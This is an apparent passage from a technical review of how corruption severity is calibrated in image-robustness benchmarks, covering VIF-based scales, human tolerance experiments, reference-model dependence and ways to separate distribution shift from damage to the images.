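*AegisBench* uses image statistics only to put the levels of each corruption in order. Each of its nine corruptions has a statistic suited to it. For smoke and dust it is contrast, measured as the spread of pixel values around their mean. For low light it is average brightness, and for flood water it is the share of the picture under water, which rises from 8% at level 1 to 39% at level 3. An automatic check confirms that each statistic's average over 20 fixed images moves in the stated direction as the level rises.

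Rain is the exception because its streaks add edges to the picture while the accompanying blur removes them, so no simple measure of edges rises or falls reliably with severity. The developers define rain's severity levels by the settings that generate it and check the result by eye.

A check like this is useful because a badly designed corruption can fail it. Aher's sensor-health index doesn't provide such a check, because it is calculated from the severity setting. A network's predictions of that index from the video frames had a correlation of only 0.34 with the assigned values, though the network may have been weak.

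*AegisBench* does not claim that images with equal statistics are equally difficult, and its results show that they may not be. At level 3, smoke and dust leave almost the same contrast, 0.0475 and 0.0489. The YOLOv11 detector found 89% of the people in one set of clean images, 39% in smoke and 6% in dust. Dust did more harm than smoke in all 18 comparisons across detectors, datasets and levels. The two hazes differ in colour, texture and the grain that the dust adds, and nobody has yet tested which of these is responsible.

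Some levels in *AegisBench* also have a physical meaning. The low-light levels keep 33%, 13% or 4.5% of the light, a loss of 1.6, 2.9 or 4.5 photographic stops, where each stop halves the light. A rescue team with a light meter can compare a real evening with these levels, but not with "level 3" in most benchmarks or with "15 points lost".

However, severity set in physical units must be scaled to the right reference size. *AegisBench* scales motion blur to the width of the frame. At level 3, the blur is 100 pixels long on one dataset's large frames and 16 pixels long on the other's small frames, although most people in both datasets are a similar size in pixels. YOLOv11 finds 0.3% of the people in the large frames and 48% in the small ones. Much of that difference may arise because the blur in the large frames is several times longer relative to a person. Scaling the blur to the size of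 the people would test this.

### VIF estimates how much visual information is left

Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) is an attempt to measure what a viewer could still learn from the altered picture. The method splits both images into components of different sizes and directions, and treats every alteration as a loss of contrast plus added noise. In simplified form,

VIF = Σ log(1 + g²S/(V + N)) / Σ log(1 + S/N).

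The sums run over all patches and components. S is the variance of the original detail, g is the factor by which contrast changes, V is the variance of the added noise, and N is the variance of a fixed noise that represents the limits of human vision.

For a patch with S = 15N, the denominator is log₂ 16 = 4. Noise with V = 4N reduces the numerator to log₂(1 + 15/5) = 2, so half the information is left and VIF is 0.5. Doubling the contrast instead gives a numerator of log₂ 61, or about 5.9, and a VIF of about 1.5, because the detail is easier to see than in the original. Adding a constant to every pixel leaves g at 1 and V at 0, so VIF stays at 1 until clipping erases detail.

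Hu and colleagues turn this into a severity scale,

Δv = max(0, 1 − VIF),

which runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for a complete loss of visual information. They also set Δv to 0 when a second measure rates the change as invisible.

VIF suits changes whose local effect resembles lost contrast and added noise, including noise, blur, frost and brightness, but not geometric changes such as rotation. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore state in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* that their method applies only to pixel-level changes. They preferred VIF to measures built on trained networks because VIF's formula makes clear which changes it suits.

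### How much change people tolerate

VIF is still a formula that involves no human viewers. Hu and colleagues included viewers because they wanted to set a requirement for safety-critical systems: a change that doesn't affect people's performance should not affect the machine's. To apply it, they needed to know how large a change people tolerate.

About 2,000 people on a crowdsourcing site took part. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and the viewer said whether it showed a car. The short exposure was meant to make the comparison with a network fairer. Hu and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs by random amounts for each of eight transformations, and five people judged each photograph. The researchers then sorted the photographs by Δv and looked for the point at which a statistical test detected that people were less accurate than on the unaltered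 photographs. The Δv values below that point form the human-tolerated range. The researchers repeated the experiment with four transformations on CIFAR-10.

| Transformation | Largest tolerated Δv, ImageNet | Largest tolerated Δv, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
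| Shifted red, green and blue values | 0.82 | not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Random colour changes | 0.48 | not tested |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the running text of the paper gives 0.8 instead of 0.87.)

These limits differ between transformations. People coped with nearly any amount of blur but began to make more mistakes when random colour changes reached a Δv of 0.48. Two transformations with the same Δv are therefore not necessarily equally hard for people, even though Δv was designed to represent human vision. The limits are also lower for the small CIFAR-10 pictures, so a new kind of image needs a new experiment. Within ImageNet the limits seem stable, since random subsets with 60% of the photographs gave curves statistically indistinguishable from the full results.

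The limits probably make human vision look somewhat better than it is. Smaller drops may have gone undetected, and a test with more viewers would have picked them up at lower values of Δv. Spotting a car is also an easy task, and someone who can still see that a blurred shape is a car might be unable to name its model or to tell one breed of dog from another.

Even so, the ranges are useful for judging preset levels. Hu and colleagues found that, even at top severity, ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost stay within what people can tolerate, while its brightness change exceeds it.

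None of the 13 networks they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. This sounds worse than it is. Under Gaussian noise within the tolerated range, ResNet-50's accuracy on the car task fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, with a standard error of 0.61 points for the difference. To pass, a network needs

drop + 1.645 × SE ≤ 0.

A network that lost nothing would fail this test about 19 times in 20. The shortfalls on CIFAR-10 were larger, up to 8 points under reduced contrast, so they are better evidence of a real gap.

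### Accuracy across the whole visual range

Shen and colleagues extended this work to what they call visually-continuous corruption robustness. Instead of looking for one limit, they measure accuracy at every value of Δv and average it:

R = ∫₀¹ a(v) dv,

where a(v) is the accuracy on images with Δv = v.

Their procedure applies a transformation of random strength to a random photograph, calculates Δv afterwards and puts the result into one of 40 bins. The accuracies in the bins then give a smooth curve that never rises, and R is the area under it. This takes less computation than adjusting each photograph until it reaches a chosen Δv, but random strengths don't spread evenly over Δv. For shot noise, their 50,000 test images covered only 59% of the range and missed most of the small changes, so part of the curve is interpolated from the accuracy on clean images.

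ImageNet-C covers less of the range, from 33% for motion blur and glass blur to 59% for brightness. Its Gaussian noise includes almost no images with Δv below 0.5. These gaps affect comparisons between networks. Two versions of one training method, NoisyMix, had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's noise, but the newer version did better over the full range. Another pair of networks ranked in the opposite order over the full range.

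In the human tests, 7,718 people sorted pictures into 16 categories, again after 200 milliseconds. They gave about 70,000 answers on images altered by 14 transformations and 50,000 on the originals. Crowdsourcing allows more participants but less control over screens and lighting than a laboratory study such as *LAION-C* (2025), which tested 19 people in a darkened room.

People's accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point, which for noise was a Δv of about 0.8, and quickly after it. Shen and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the human accuracy curves for four types of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform) from one another, or those for five types of blur. Above a Δv of 0.8, however, networks were more accurate with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. Two transformations can therefore be equally severe on the VIF scale and equally hard for people but reduce a network's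 accuracy by different amounts.

None of the 21 networks tested matched human accuracy over the whole range. Each network's score is 1 minus the fraction of the area under the human accuracy curve that lies above the network's curve. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.52 for frost, and 0.69 after further training on about 12,000 images that covered the full range. Under Gaussian noise, the best three networks were more accurate than people once Δv passed 0.85.

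### What each scale holds equal

Accuracy-based calibration has the opposite fault to the image measures. It equalises the harm to one model and leaves the change in the image free. All four of these sets leave Zhang and colleagues' classifier at 46%:

| Transformation | Level | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels replaced by black or white | 2 | 20.1 | 0.59 |
| Black pixels on a regular grid | 4 | 15.3 | 0.38 |
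| Scattered opaque spots | 4 | 14.3 | 0.74 |
| Fog | 3 | 12.7 | 0.53 |

The fog has more than five times the squared pixel error of the black and white specks but causes the same loss of accuracy. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes image quality and task performance as linked but not interchangeable, which is consistent with these numbers.

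| Scale | What it holds equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Physical unit, such as stops of light | The modelled cause of the change | Its effect on pixels, people and models |
| PSNR | Average squared pixel error | Where and how the error is arranged |
| SSIM | Average similarity of local patterns | Whether the change hits the object |
| 1 − VIF | Estimated loss of visual information | Accuracy of people and models |
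| Human accuracy | Difficulty for the people tested, on their task | Accuracy of models |
| Reference model's accuracy | That model's loss | Image change, difficulty for people and other models |

The choice depends on what the researcher wants to find out. Tests of an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls by 10 points need severity calibrated by accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues' classifier lost between 15 and 56 points on images at about 18 dB. Image measures or physical units are better for a benchmark that has to stay comparable for years, as long as nobody assumes that equal levels are equally difficult. The range that humans tolerate is the most direct scale for testing whether a system fails where a person would not, but it requires a new experiment for each task and type of image.

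Researchers who calibrate by accuracy can also report PSNR, SSIM and VIF at the chosen strength. This takes little extra work because they already have the original and transformed versions of every photograph. The figures also remain meaningful after the reference model is no longer used.

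## Does a severity set on one model hold for another?

In the worked example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.133 lowered one classifier's accuracy by 10 points. The same noise may lower another classifier's accuracy by 4 or 20 points. The 10-point drop also doesn't measure the first classifier's robustness, because the researcher chose the noise to produce that drop.

### Circular results

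If a researcher sets the noise separately for classifiers A and B so that each loses 15 points of accuracy, the equal losses don't show that the two are equally robust to noise. Any two classifiers would give the same result, as long as noise can lower their accuracy that far.

Setting the strength on A alone and then testing both models is better, because B's drop is then a real measurement. But A still has an advantage if the researcher repeats this for ten transformations. A loses 15 points on every one, so it seems to have no particular weakness, while B's losses vary, partly because the strengths were set on A. If A is unusually robust to fog, the fog must be very thick to lower A's score by 15 points, and B then looks bad at fog.

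None of this matters when the drop in accuracy is a condition of the experiment rather than its result. For example, a researcher testing whether a certain classifier's alarm sounds should set the severity of the shifts on that classifier. Comparing the alarm's performance on two classifiers takes more care. The more robust classifier needs more heavily altered images to lose the same number of points, so an alarm that monitors the images can detect the shift more easily.

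### One stream, nine networks

CCC is a stream of changing corruptions that holds a ResNet-50 at a steady accuracy, and it directly tests whether a severity level carries over to other models. Press and colleagues ran eight other networks on the same streams without adaptation. AugMix and DeepAugment are the augmentation methods from the comparison of ImageNet-C with ImageNet-C̄. The last three types of network in this list of accuracies are vision transformers or closely related networks.

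| Network | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.2% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50 (reference) | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 27.9% | 5.6% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 38.9% | 24.3% |
| ResNeXt-101 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 47.8% | 15.6% |
| Swin-T | 33.2% | 9.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 42.0% | 22.0% |
| MaxViT-T | 45.1% | 22.0% |

A stream set to about 17% thus gives between 12% and 48%. Differences in accuracy on clean photographs explain only part of this range. In the supplement to CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues list clean ImageNet accuracies of 71.5% for a ResNet-18 and 85.2% for one of the best versions of ViT-B/16, a gap of about 14 points.

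Three of the rows are ResNet-50 models trained in different ways, and their scores on CCC-Medium differ by almost 22 points. The description "calibrated on ResNet-50" is therefore incomplete without the training method.

The names of the difficulty levels don't carry over either. Without adaptation, ViT-B/16 gets 42.0% of images right on CCC-Medium, while the reference model, ResNet-50, gets 34.1% right on CCC-Easy. The adaptation method EATA improved ResNet-50's accuracy at every difficulty but lowered ViT-B/16's on CCC-Medium to 38.5%. Harder images can't explain the drop, because CCC-Medium was easier for ViT-B/16 than CCC-Easy was for ResNet-50.

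Two numbers in the CCC-Hard column appear to be swapped: 24.3% for the ResNet-50 with both augmentations and 15.6% for the ResNeXt-101. On CCC-Medium, EATA improved these networks by 13.4 and 10.7 points, respectively. The published CCC-Hard figures imply gains of 6.0 and 20.7 points, but swapping them would give 14.7 and 12.0, much closer to the CCC-Medium gains. A swap would also put all nine networks in the same order on both streams, apart from ties. CCC's ranking would then hold across a large change in difficulty, even though its accuracy levels don't transfer. If the published figures are right, the ResNeXt-101 falls from first place on CCC-Medium to fourth on CCC-Hard.

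### Steady difficulty transfers more easily than its level

Press and colleagues also report that the accuracy of unadapted vision transformers stays stable along the stream. This is compatible with the large differences in the table. If a transformer's accuracy depends only on the accuracy a that ResNet-50 would have on the same images, through some function g(a), then a stream that keeps a fixed also keeps g(a) fixed. The two models would have the same accuracy only if g(a) were equal to a.

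The argument holds only if g is the same for every corruption. A transformer that is unusually sensitive to fog would still do worse whenever fog appeared, and an average over many transitions could hide this. CCC is therefore a reasonable test of whether a transformer's accuracy decays over millions of images, but it is less reliable for explaining a dip that lasts for one transition.

Recent results on models that take both pictures and text suggest that g does differ between transformations. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, asked 14 such models 273 multiple-choice questions, each with pictures or video and a soundtrack. They altered the material in 14 ways. These are some of the losses when they applied visual noise or covered parts of the picture, both at the highest of four severity levels:

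| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop with noise | Drop with occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6% | 3.3 points | 3.1 points |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 71.2% | 9.8 points | 5.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 10.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 13.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4% | 15.6 points | 3.3 points |

With Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus as the reference model, the noise and the occlusion would count as equally severe, but on Gemini 3.5 Flash the noise lowers accuracy nearly five times as much as the occlusion does. High clean accuracy does not ensure robustness to noise. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores about 5 points higher than Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus on clean images and almost 8 points lower under noise.

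With 273 questions, each drop has a standard error of perhaps 2 or 3 points, so the near-equality in the first row could be chance. The gap between 3.3 and 15.6 is less likely to be chance, but two other things could contribute to it. Human checkers removed some altered clips as uninterpretable, so clean and altered accuracy may come from slightly different questions. Also, a model that relies more on the text and sound will lose less accuracy when the picture deteriorates, even if it is no better at interpreting noisy images.

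The harder of two transformations can even differ from model to model. *COD10K-C* (2026) tests systems that outline camouflaged animals and other hidden objects, and scores the overlap with the correct outline from 0 to 1. At severity level 5, motion blur was slightly harder than Gaussian noise for SINet-v2, which scored 0.439 under blur and 0.466 under noise, but clearly easier for RobustCODLite, which scored 0.562 under blur and 0.477 under noise.

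Saxena and colleagues found similar differences between families of vision-language models. Strong shot noise lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' by 5.1, while strong pixelation lowered the InternVL models' scores by 13.0 points and the Qwen models' by 6.1. On MMMU-Pro, the harder question set, the share of the 133 altered versions that counted as severe failures ranged from 3.8% for two of the models to 27.1% for Gemma, though small samples and low clean accuracy exaggerate this contrast. On MMBench, the range was 3.8% to 9.8%.

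The most harmful transformations are fairly consistent across models. On MMBench, each of the nine models lost between 26 and 34 points on its worst setting, and strong upsampling and strong elastic warping were among the worst for all of them. A strength that causes close to the largest drop in one model is probably harsh for other models too. Differences between models matter more for the moderate drops that most calibrations aim for.

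### Rankings that change with severity

Calibrating severity to match one target drop in accuracy sets a single strength, and the best model at that strength may not be the best at another. Dünkel and colleagues measured this with generated images in which snow, fog or an artistic style gradually increases. For painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than its competitors at low strengths but more at high ones.

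Dünkel and colleagues found that the ranking of three sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and four sizes of DeiT3, a vision transformer, changed across seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast transformation. Contrast reduction involves no random draws, so noise seeds can't have caused these changes, but the choice of photographs could have.

The number of these changes that count as real depends on the threshold for a tie. For the generated pictures, Dünkel and colleagues treat two models as tied if their one-standard-error intervals overlap. If the errors are equal and independent, two models can then count as different when they are only 1.4 standard errors of the difference apart. Two models that perform equally well would be at least that far apart by chance about one time in six. The models were tested on the same pictures, which usually makes the true error of a comparison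 smaller than it would be with independent errors. The supplement describes some of the changes as statistically stable.

Some reversals are too large to worry about. CLIP is a family of models that learned from pictures and captions collected on the web. Averaged over all 14 generated shifts, a CLIP model and a small ConvNeXt had these accuracies:

| Shift scale | CLIP ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
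|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 88% |
| 2 | 86% | 84% |
| 2.5 | 81% | 77% |
| Average of six scales | 86% | 87% |

The average makes the two look nearly equal, although ConvNeXt leads by 5 points at one end and trails by 4 at the other.

These figures also show that the choice of reference model can decide which model comes out ahead. If the target is a drop of 4 points, ConvNeXt-Tiny reaches it at scale 1.5, where it leads the CLIP model by one point. The CLIP model reaches it at about 2.25, where linear interpolation gives it a lead of about three points. Two laboratories could therefore agree on the target, run the same tests on the same pictures and still recommend different models, because each would find its own reference model ahead.

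The CLIP model's lead calls for caution because Dünkel and colleagues discard generated pictures that no longer seem to show the right object, and three of the four measures in their filter appear to use CLIP's features. They kept networks trained on ImageNet out of the filter to avoid biasing the test, but the filter is now more likely to remove pictures that CLIP fails to recognise. The CLIP model trails ConvNeXt-Tiny by 14 points on real ImageNet photographs and by 5 on the unshifted generated pictures, though the easier selection of 100 classes may explain much of that difference. Still, a network used to filter test images influences the measured severity in much the same way as a reference model does.

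### Corruptions that a model has already seen

Training data can make a transformation milder for one model than for another. *LAION-C* argues that this has undermined ImageNet-C. A network trained only on ImageNet gets few images with heavy noise or compression, but newer models train on huge, largely unfiltered web collections such as LAION, where blurred, noisy and compressed pictures are common. A newer model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because the test images resemble its training data. A noise level that lowers an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's score by 15 points is a poor guide to how a newer model will respond to something unfamiliar.

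The argument is plausible. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise during training, helped much more with ImageNet-C's corruptions than with unfamiliar ones, as Mintun and colleagues showed. It is harder to establish how unfamiliar a given set of images is to a web-trained model. *LAION-C* offers three kinds of evidence that its own six artificial distortions are less familiar than ImageNet-C's:

- Searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms easily turns up pictures with similar defects.
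- Models find the new distortions harder. Their accuracy is also more varied on the new set, while on a matching 16-class version of ImageNet-C it has levelled off.
- In the feature space of a CLIP-trained network, the distance from LAION is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

The search shows that the training data contains such pictures, but not how many. The second item can't distinguish unfamiliar images from images that are simply harder to recognise.

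The feature distance is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images. A network turns every image into a list of numbers, its features. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices that describe their spread, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A larger distance means that the sets differ more on average. It doesn't show whether the training set contains images like those in the test.

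Suppose, as an invented example, that blurriness is the only feature measured. 98% of web pictures have a blurriness of 0 and 2% have a blurriness of 10, while every test picture has 10. The web pictures then have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.4, so the distance is (10 − 0.2)² + 1.4² = 98. If no web picture were blurred, the distance would be 100. The two distances are almost the same, even though a collection of 400 million pictures would contain 8 million blurred examples to learn from in the first case and none in the second.

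The strength of the distortions also affects the distance, so part of the gap between 40 and 70 may reflect harsher distortions in LAION-C. Content affects it too, because photographs of single, centred objects differ from the average web picture even when unaltered. The features come from a CLIP network, which may have learned to ignore blur and so place blurred pictures close to sharp ones. A fairer comparison would first match the two sets for difficulty on a network trained on neither kind of distortion, and measure the unaltered photographs as a baseline.

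Training also changes severity in ways other than familiarity. Dünkel and colleagues tested several versions of ViT-B/16. At the largest scale of their generated shifts, the version trained with labels on standard ImageNet scored 69%, one with prior training on a larger labelled set scored 75%, and one that started from CLIP scored 86%. A version that first learned to fill in missing parts of the same ImageNet photographs scored 78%. It had no extra pictures to learn from, so its improvement over the first version must come from the training method.

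### Choosing a reference and reporting it

For a drift detector, the reference should be the model that the detector monitors, and calibration should be repeated when that model is updated. For a benchmark, the choice is more open. A weak reference loses 15 points at a mild strength, where strong models may all do well. A strong reference needs a harsher strength to lose as much, which can push weak models close to guessing. Press and colleagues considered AlexNet out of date as a reference and used ResNet-50, but modern networks now outperform that too. A sensible reference is about as capable as the models under test but not one of them. Its weights should be public, because a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only through its servers.

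A small difference in accuracy can determine which model is chosen as the reference. Saxena and colleagues scale their scores using the model with the lowest clean accuracy. On MMMU-Pro this is Molmo2-8B, at 31.2%, just below Qwen3-VL-4B at 31.5%, a difference of about two answers out of 532.

Using a panel of reference models makes the result less dependent on such accidents. The researcher chooses the strength at which the panel's median loss equals the target, and also reports the range of losses. At least half of the models that Kang and colleagues tested lost between 8.9 and 11.9 points to noise, so the median would have been much more typical than the losses of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus (3.3 points) or Baichuan-Omni-1.5 (15.7 points). If the panel's members are also being ranked, each can be left out in turn and tested at the strength chosen using the others.

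The models in the panel should differ in more than size. Saxena and colleagues found similar rates of severe failure on MMBench among the three InternVL models they tested (8.3 to 9.8%) and among the three Qwen models (3.8 to 5.3%), so adding a bigger model from the same family provides little new information. Training data should vary too, because a panel of networks trained only on ImageNet will overstate the severity of noise for web-trained models.

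Averaging over a panel also tends to smooth the curve that the search follows. Hasan and Peng found that the average error of their 26 crowd-counting models rose steadily with severity for all 23 corruptions, but they warn that this need not hold for each model or image. A panel can therefore make the search easier while hiding the fact that one of its models does better at a higher severity. It also multiplies the computation, which hardly matters for a single transformation but would matter for CCC's 463 million images.

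For ranking models, the whole curve A(s) is more informative than any single calibrated point, and its horizontal axis doesn't depend on a reference. Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at several scales for this reason. They also record each image's failure point, the smallest scale at which a model misclassifies it. The failure points for snow are spread gradually over the scales, but many of those for cartoon style fall around 1.5, perhaps because the networks start to classify images as "comic book", an ImageNet class. Failure points don't show whether a model classifies an image correctly again at a larger scale, so they can't replace the curve where accuracy recovers. Plotting the curves for noise and fog on the same axis also requires a common scale, such as one based on the image.

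Recalibrating for each model is legitimate if the researcher reports the strengths used. If model A loses 15 points at a noise standard deviation of 0.10 and model B loses 15 points at 0.20, the drops are equal only because the researcher calibrated for them, but the strengths show that B tolerates twice as much noise. The comparison may come out differently for a 5-point target.

Publishing the parameter values and the reference model takes almost no effort, whichever method is used to set severity. The names of the CCC sets that Press and colleagues released include a baseline accuracy (0, 20 or 40), a speed and a seed, but not the reference model. Someone who runs ViT-B/16 on a set labelled 20 and gets an accuracy near 42% might conclude that adaptation worked, even though the model reaches that accuracy without adaptation. A usable label for the noise in the worked example would include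 its standard deviation of 0.133, the point in the image pipeline where the researcher added it, the exact weights of the reference model, and that model's accuracy with and without the noise. Anyone with a newer model could then apply the same noise and measure how much that model's accuracy drops.

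## How can one tell a shift from damage to the data?

Suppose a ten-class classifier labels 5,000 photographs with 90% accuracy. If a researcher replaces 625 of them, or 12.5%, with blank grey pictures, accuracy falls to 80%. The classifier still gets 90% of the other photographs right, and it gets 10% of the blanks right by chance:

0.875 × 90% + 0.125 × 10% = 80%.

The blank images produce the target drop of 10 points, just as the Gaussian noise did in the worked calibration. A better classifier might classify the noisy photographs correctly, but none could tell what the blank images originally showed.

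To separate the two cases, let A*(s) be the accuracy of the best possible classifier on images transformed at strength s. Let G(s) = A*(s) − A(s) be the reference model's shortfall from it. The drop is then

D(s) = [A*(0) − A*(s)] + [G(s) − G(0)].

The first bracket is the damage, and the second is how much further the model falls short of the best possible accuracy. If every original photograph is readable, the best possible accuracy on the originals, A*(0), is 100%. With the blanks it is 88.75%, so the damage is 11.25 points. The damage is larger than the 10-point drop in the model's accuracy because the classifier had already misclassified a tenth of the photographs that the blanks replaced.

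Nobody can measure A*(s) directly, but if any person or model reaches 85% on the transformed images, then A*(s) must be at least 85%, apart from sampling error. Most checks for damage therefore look for a person or model that can still do the task.

### What each family of transformations destroys

Brightening destroys detail by clipping. Level 3 of ImageNet-C's brightness corruption adds 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so every grey value of 0.7 or more becomes 1, and the brightest 77 of a file's 256 values merge into one. At level 5, the whole brighter half of the scale merges. Darkening loses less detail. Multiplying by 0.4 reduces the 256 values to 103, but dividing by 0.4 afterwards restores each original value to within one or two steps.

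Multiplying contrast by 0.05 leaves about 13 grey levels after rounding (0.05 × 255 = 12.75), so each new level stands for about 20 old ones. Much of the picture can still be recovered, because the average brightness stays the same and anyone who knows the factor can multiply each pixel's distance from the average by 20. The four grey pixels of the running example started at about 26, 77, 102 and 204, and severity level 5 turned them into 98, 101, 102 and 107. Reversing the change gives 22, 82, 102 and 202. Texture fainter than about 20 of the original levels, such as fur in shadow, may be permanently lost.

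The pixels under an opaque overlay cannot be recovered from the image, but if the overlay covers only sky, the label may not depend on them.

Noise hides faint detail but can leave large shapes readable. Suppose two neighbouring areas, each of n pixels, differ in brightness by 0.1. With noise of standard deviation σ, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At level 5, where σ is 0.38, this is about 0.027 for areas of 400 pixels, so the difference stands out. For areas of 25 pixels it is about 0.107, which is larger than the difference. A network might still find the outline of a large animal but not the pattern on its coat.

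A weak model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a transformation has removed the information needed to label an image. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that AlexNet scores 40.6% under a brightness corruption and 8.4% under a contrast corruption. A ResNet-50 that learned its features with DINO, a training method that needs no labels, scores 58.9% and 52.4% on the same corruptions. Because the ResNet-50 correctly classifies more than half of the contrast-corrupted images, AlexNet's score understates how many of them can still be labeled.

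### Does the label still hold?

Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *DC4L*, define label preservation with an oracle, an imaginary classifier C* that always gives the correct label. A transformation T preserves the label if

C*(T(x)) = C*(x) for every image x.

A label-preserving transformation must keep the label correct for every image, so an opaque block fails if it completely hides the dog in even one image. Lin and colleagues nevertheless treat all the corruptions in ImageNet-C as label-preserving.

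A transformation can break this condition by making the label unreadable, as the block does, or by making a different label correct. Synthetic cloud can do the second when the task is to outline clouds in satellite images. If a researcher paints a cloud over a clear field, the label still marks the field as clear, so a model that correctly outlines the new cloud loses points. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore leaves synthetic cloud out of its outlining tasks.

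The same study does use synthetic cloud to test scene classification. The average accuracy of its 16 networks falls from 84% on clean images to 34% at level 3 and 15% at level 5, where cloud covers the whole picture. The study calls its shifts covariate only "to the extent that the label remains recoverable", and it is doubtful that the label can be recovered under full cloud cover. Sensor noise at level 5 lowers accuracy to 8%, about what guessing would give. These accuracies alone can't show how much of the loss comes from damage to the images and how much from the networks' own failure.

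In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) chose transformations that would keep each image's label correct. They tested systems that inspect products for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. One product is a box with 15 compartments that should each hold one pushpin. Brightening can turn a pale part as white as its surroundings, so a complete box may seem to lack a pin, which makes its "normal" label wrong. They therefore changed brightness only by darkening the images, to 80, 60 or 40% of the original. They also shrank the pictures within the frame instead of enlarging them, because enlarging would cut off parts at the edges.

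If a transformation unavoidably changes the correct answer, researchers can sometimes update the label to match. Hasan and Peng do this when cropping removes people from an image of a crowd.

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019), an early benchmark, started with 31 corruptions of handwritten digits and gave each a single strength, high enough to mislead networks but low enough that a person would still see the same digit. Mu and Gilmer kept 15 of them, aiming for corruptions that were non-trivial for models, preserved the digit's meaning, were realistic, and added to the breadth of the set. A simple network's accuracy fell from 99.22% on clean digits to an average of 91.21% on corrupted ones, an elevenfold increase in errors. After looking at the misclassified images themselves, Mu and Gilmer judged that a person could easily classify most of them correctly, but they did not measure other people's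 accuracy.

The pattern of wrong labels can warn of damage with little extra work. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes how to create label errors deliberately by corrupting images before labelling them. Strong noise often increases the share of CIFAR-10 pictures labelled "frog", and blur often increases the share labelled "cat", while brightness hardly changes the proportions. A pile-up in one class is suspicious because blank images would also all get the same label. It isn't proof of damage, since the labeller may just be biased towards "frog" when a picture is noisy. The label "frog" carries no information about the pictures that receive it if they are an even mixture of all ten classes, but it still carries some if half of them are frogs.

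### Can people still do the task?

If people can name the object in a transformed image, the image must still contain the information needed to identify it. A small check of this kind needs only the images on which the model's answer changed. Suppose noise turns 11% of a classifier's answers from right to wrong, or 550 out of 5,000. A person who doesn't know the labels looks at 200 of these images and can't name the object in 40. That is 20%, so about 2.2 percentage points of the drop may be due to damage, with a 95% range of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 points. The person should also see some unaltered photographs, because people misname some of those too.

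*LAION-C* includes a more thorough human test. The benchmark has 4,368 photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and applies six artificial distortions to each at five levels:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with a small picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the photograph sideways and moves its colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the photograph as short line segments, each in the average colour of the area it replaces.
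- Geometric shapes scatters 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures over it.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

The developers chose the severity levels by performance, so that accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to chance. At the top level, either people or a ViT-B network should do no better than guessing.

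Nineteen participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds in a darkened room and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. They gave 11,400 answers, or about 380 for each combination of distortion and level. The practice rounds used other distortions so that participants could not get used to the ones in the test. On average, they were right 47% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

That people fail to recognize these images is weak evidence of damage. On the luminance checkerboard, participants averaged 53.1% and the best scored 63.4%, but one network scored 98.6% without any training on that distortion. Nearly all the pictures people got wrong must therefore have contained enough information to identify the category. The participants had little time and no practice, and might have done better with more of both.

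### Can a network learn to read the transformed images?

A network can get far more practice than a person. The developers of *LAION-C* took ViT-H, a large vision transformer that scored 99.8% on the undistorted photographs, and trained it further on more than 336,000 distorted images. They made these from ImageNet's training photographs, while the test pictures come from its validation set, so the network could not succeed by memorising the test pictures. The last column of this table gives the share of the lost accuracy that the training restored:

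| Distortion | Average person | ViT-H before | ViT-H after | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitched | 71.0% | 69.8% | 96.8% | 90% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 51.2% | 93.6% | 87% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 88.2% | 97.8% | 83% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 64.4% | 89.8% | 72% |
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 45.2% | 80.6% | 65% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 24.6% | 67.4% | 57% |

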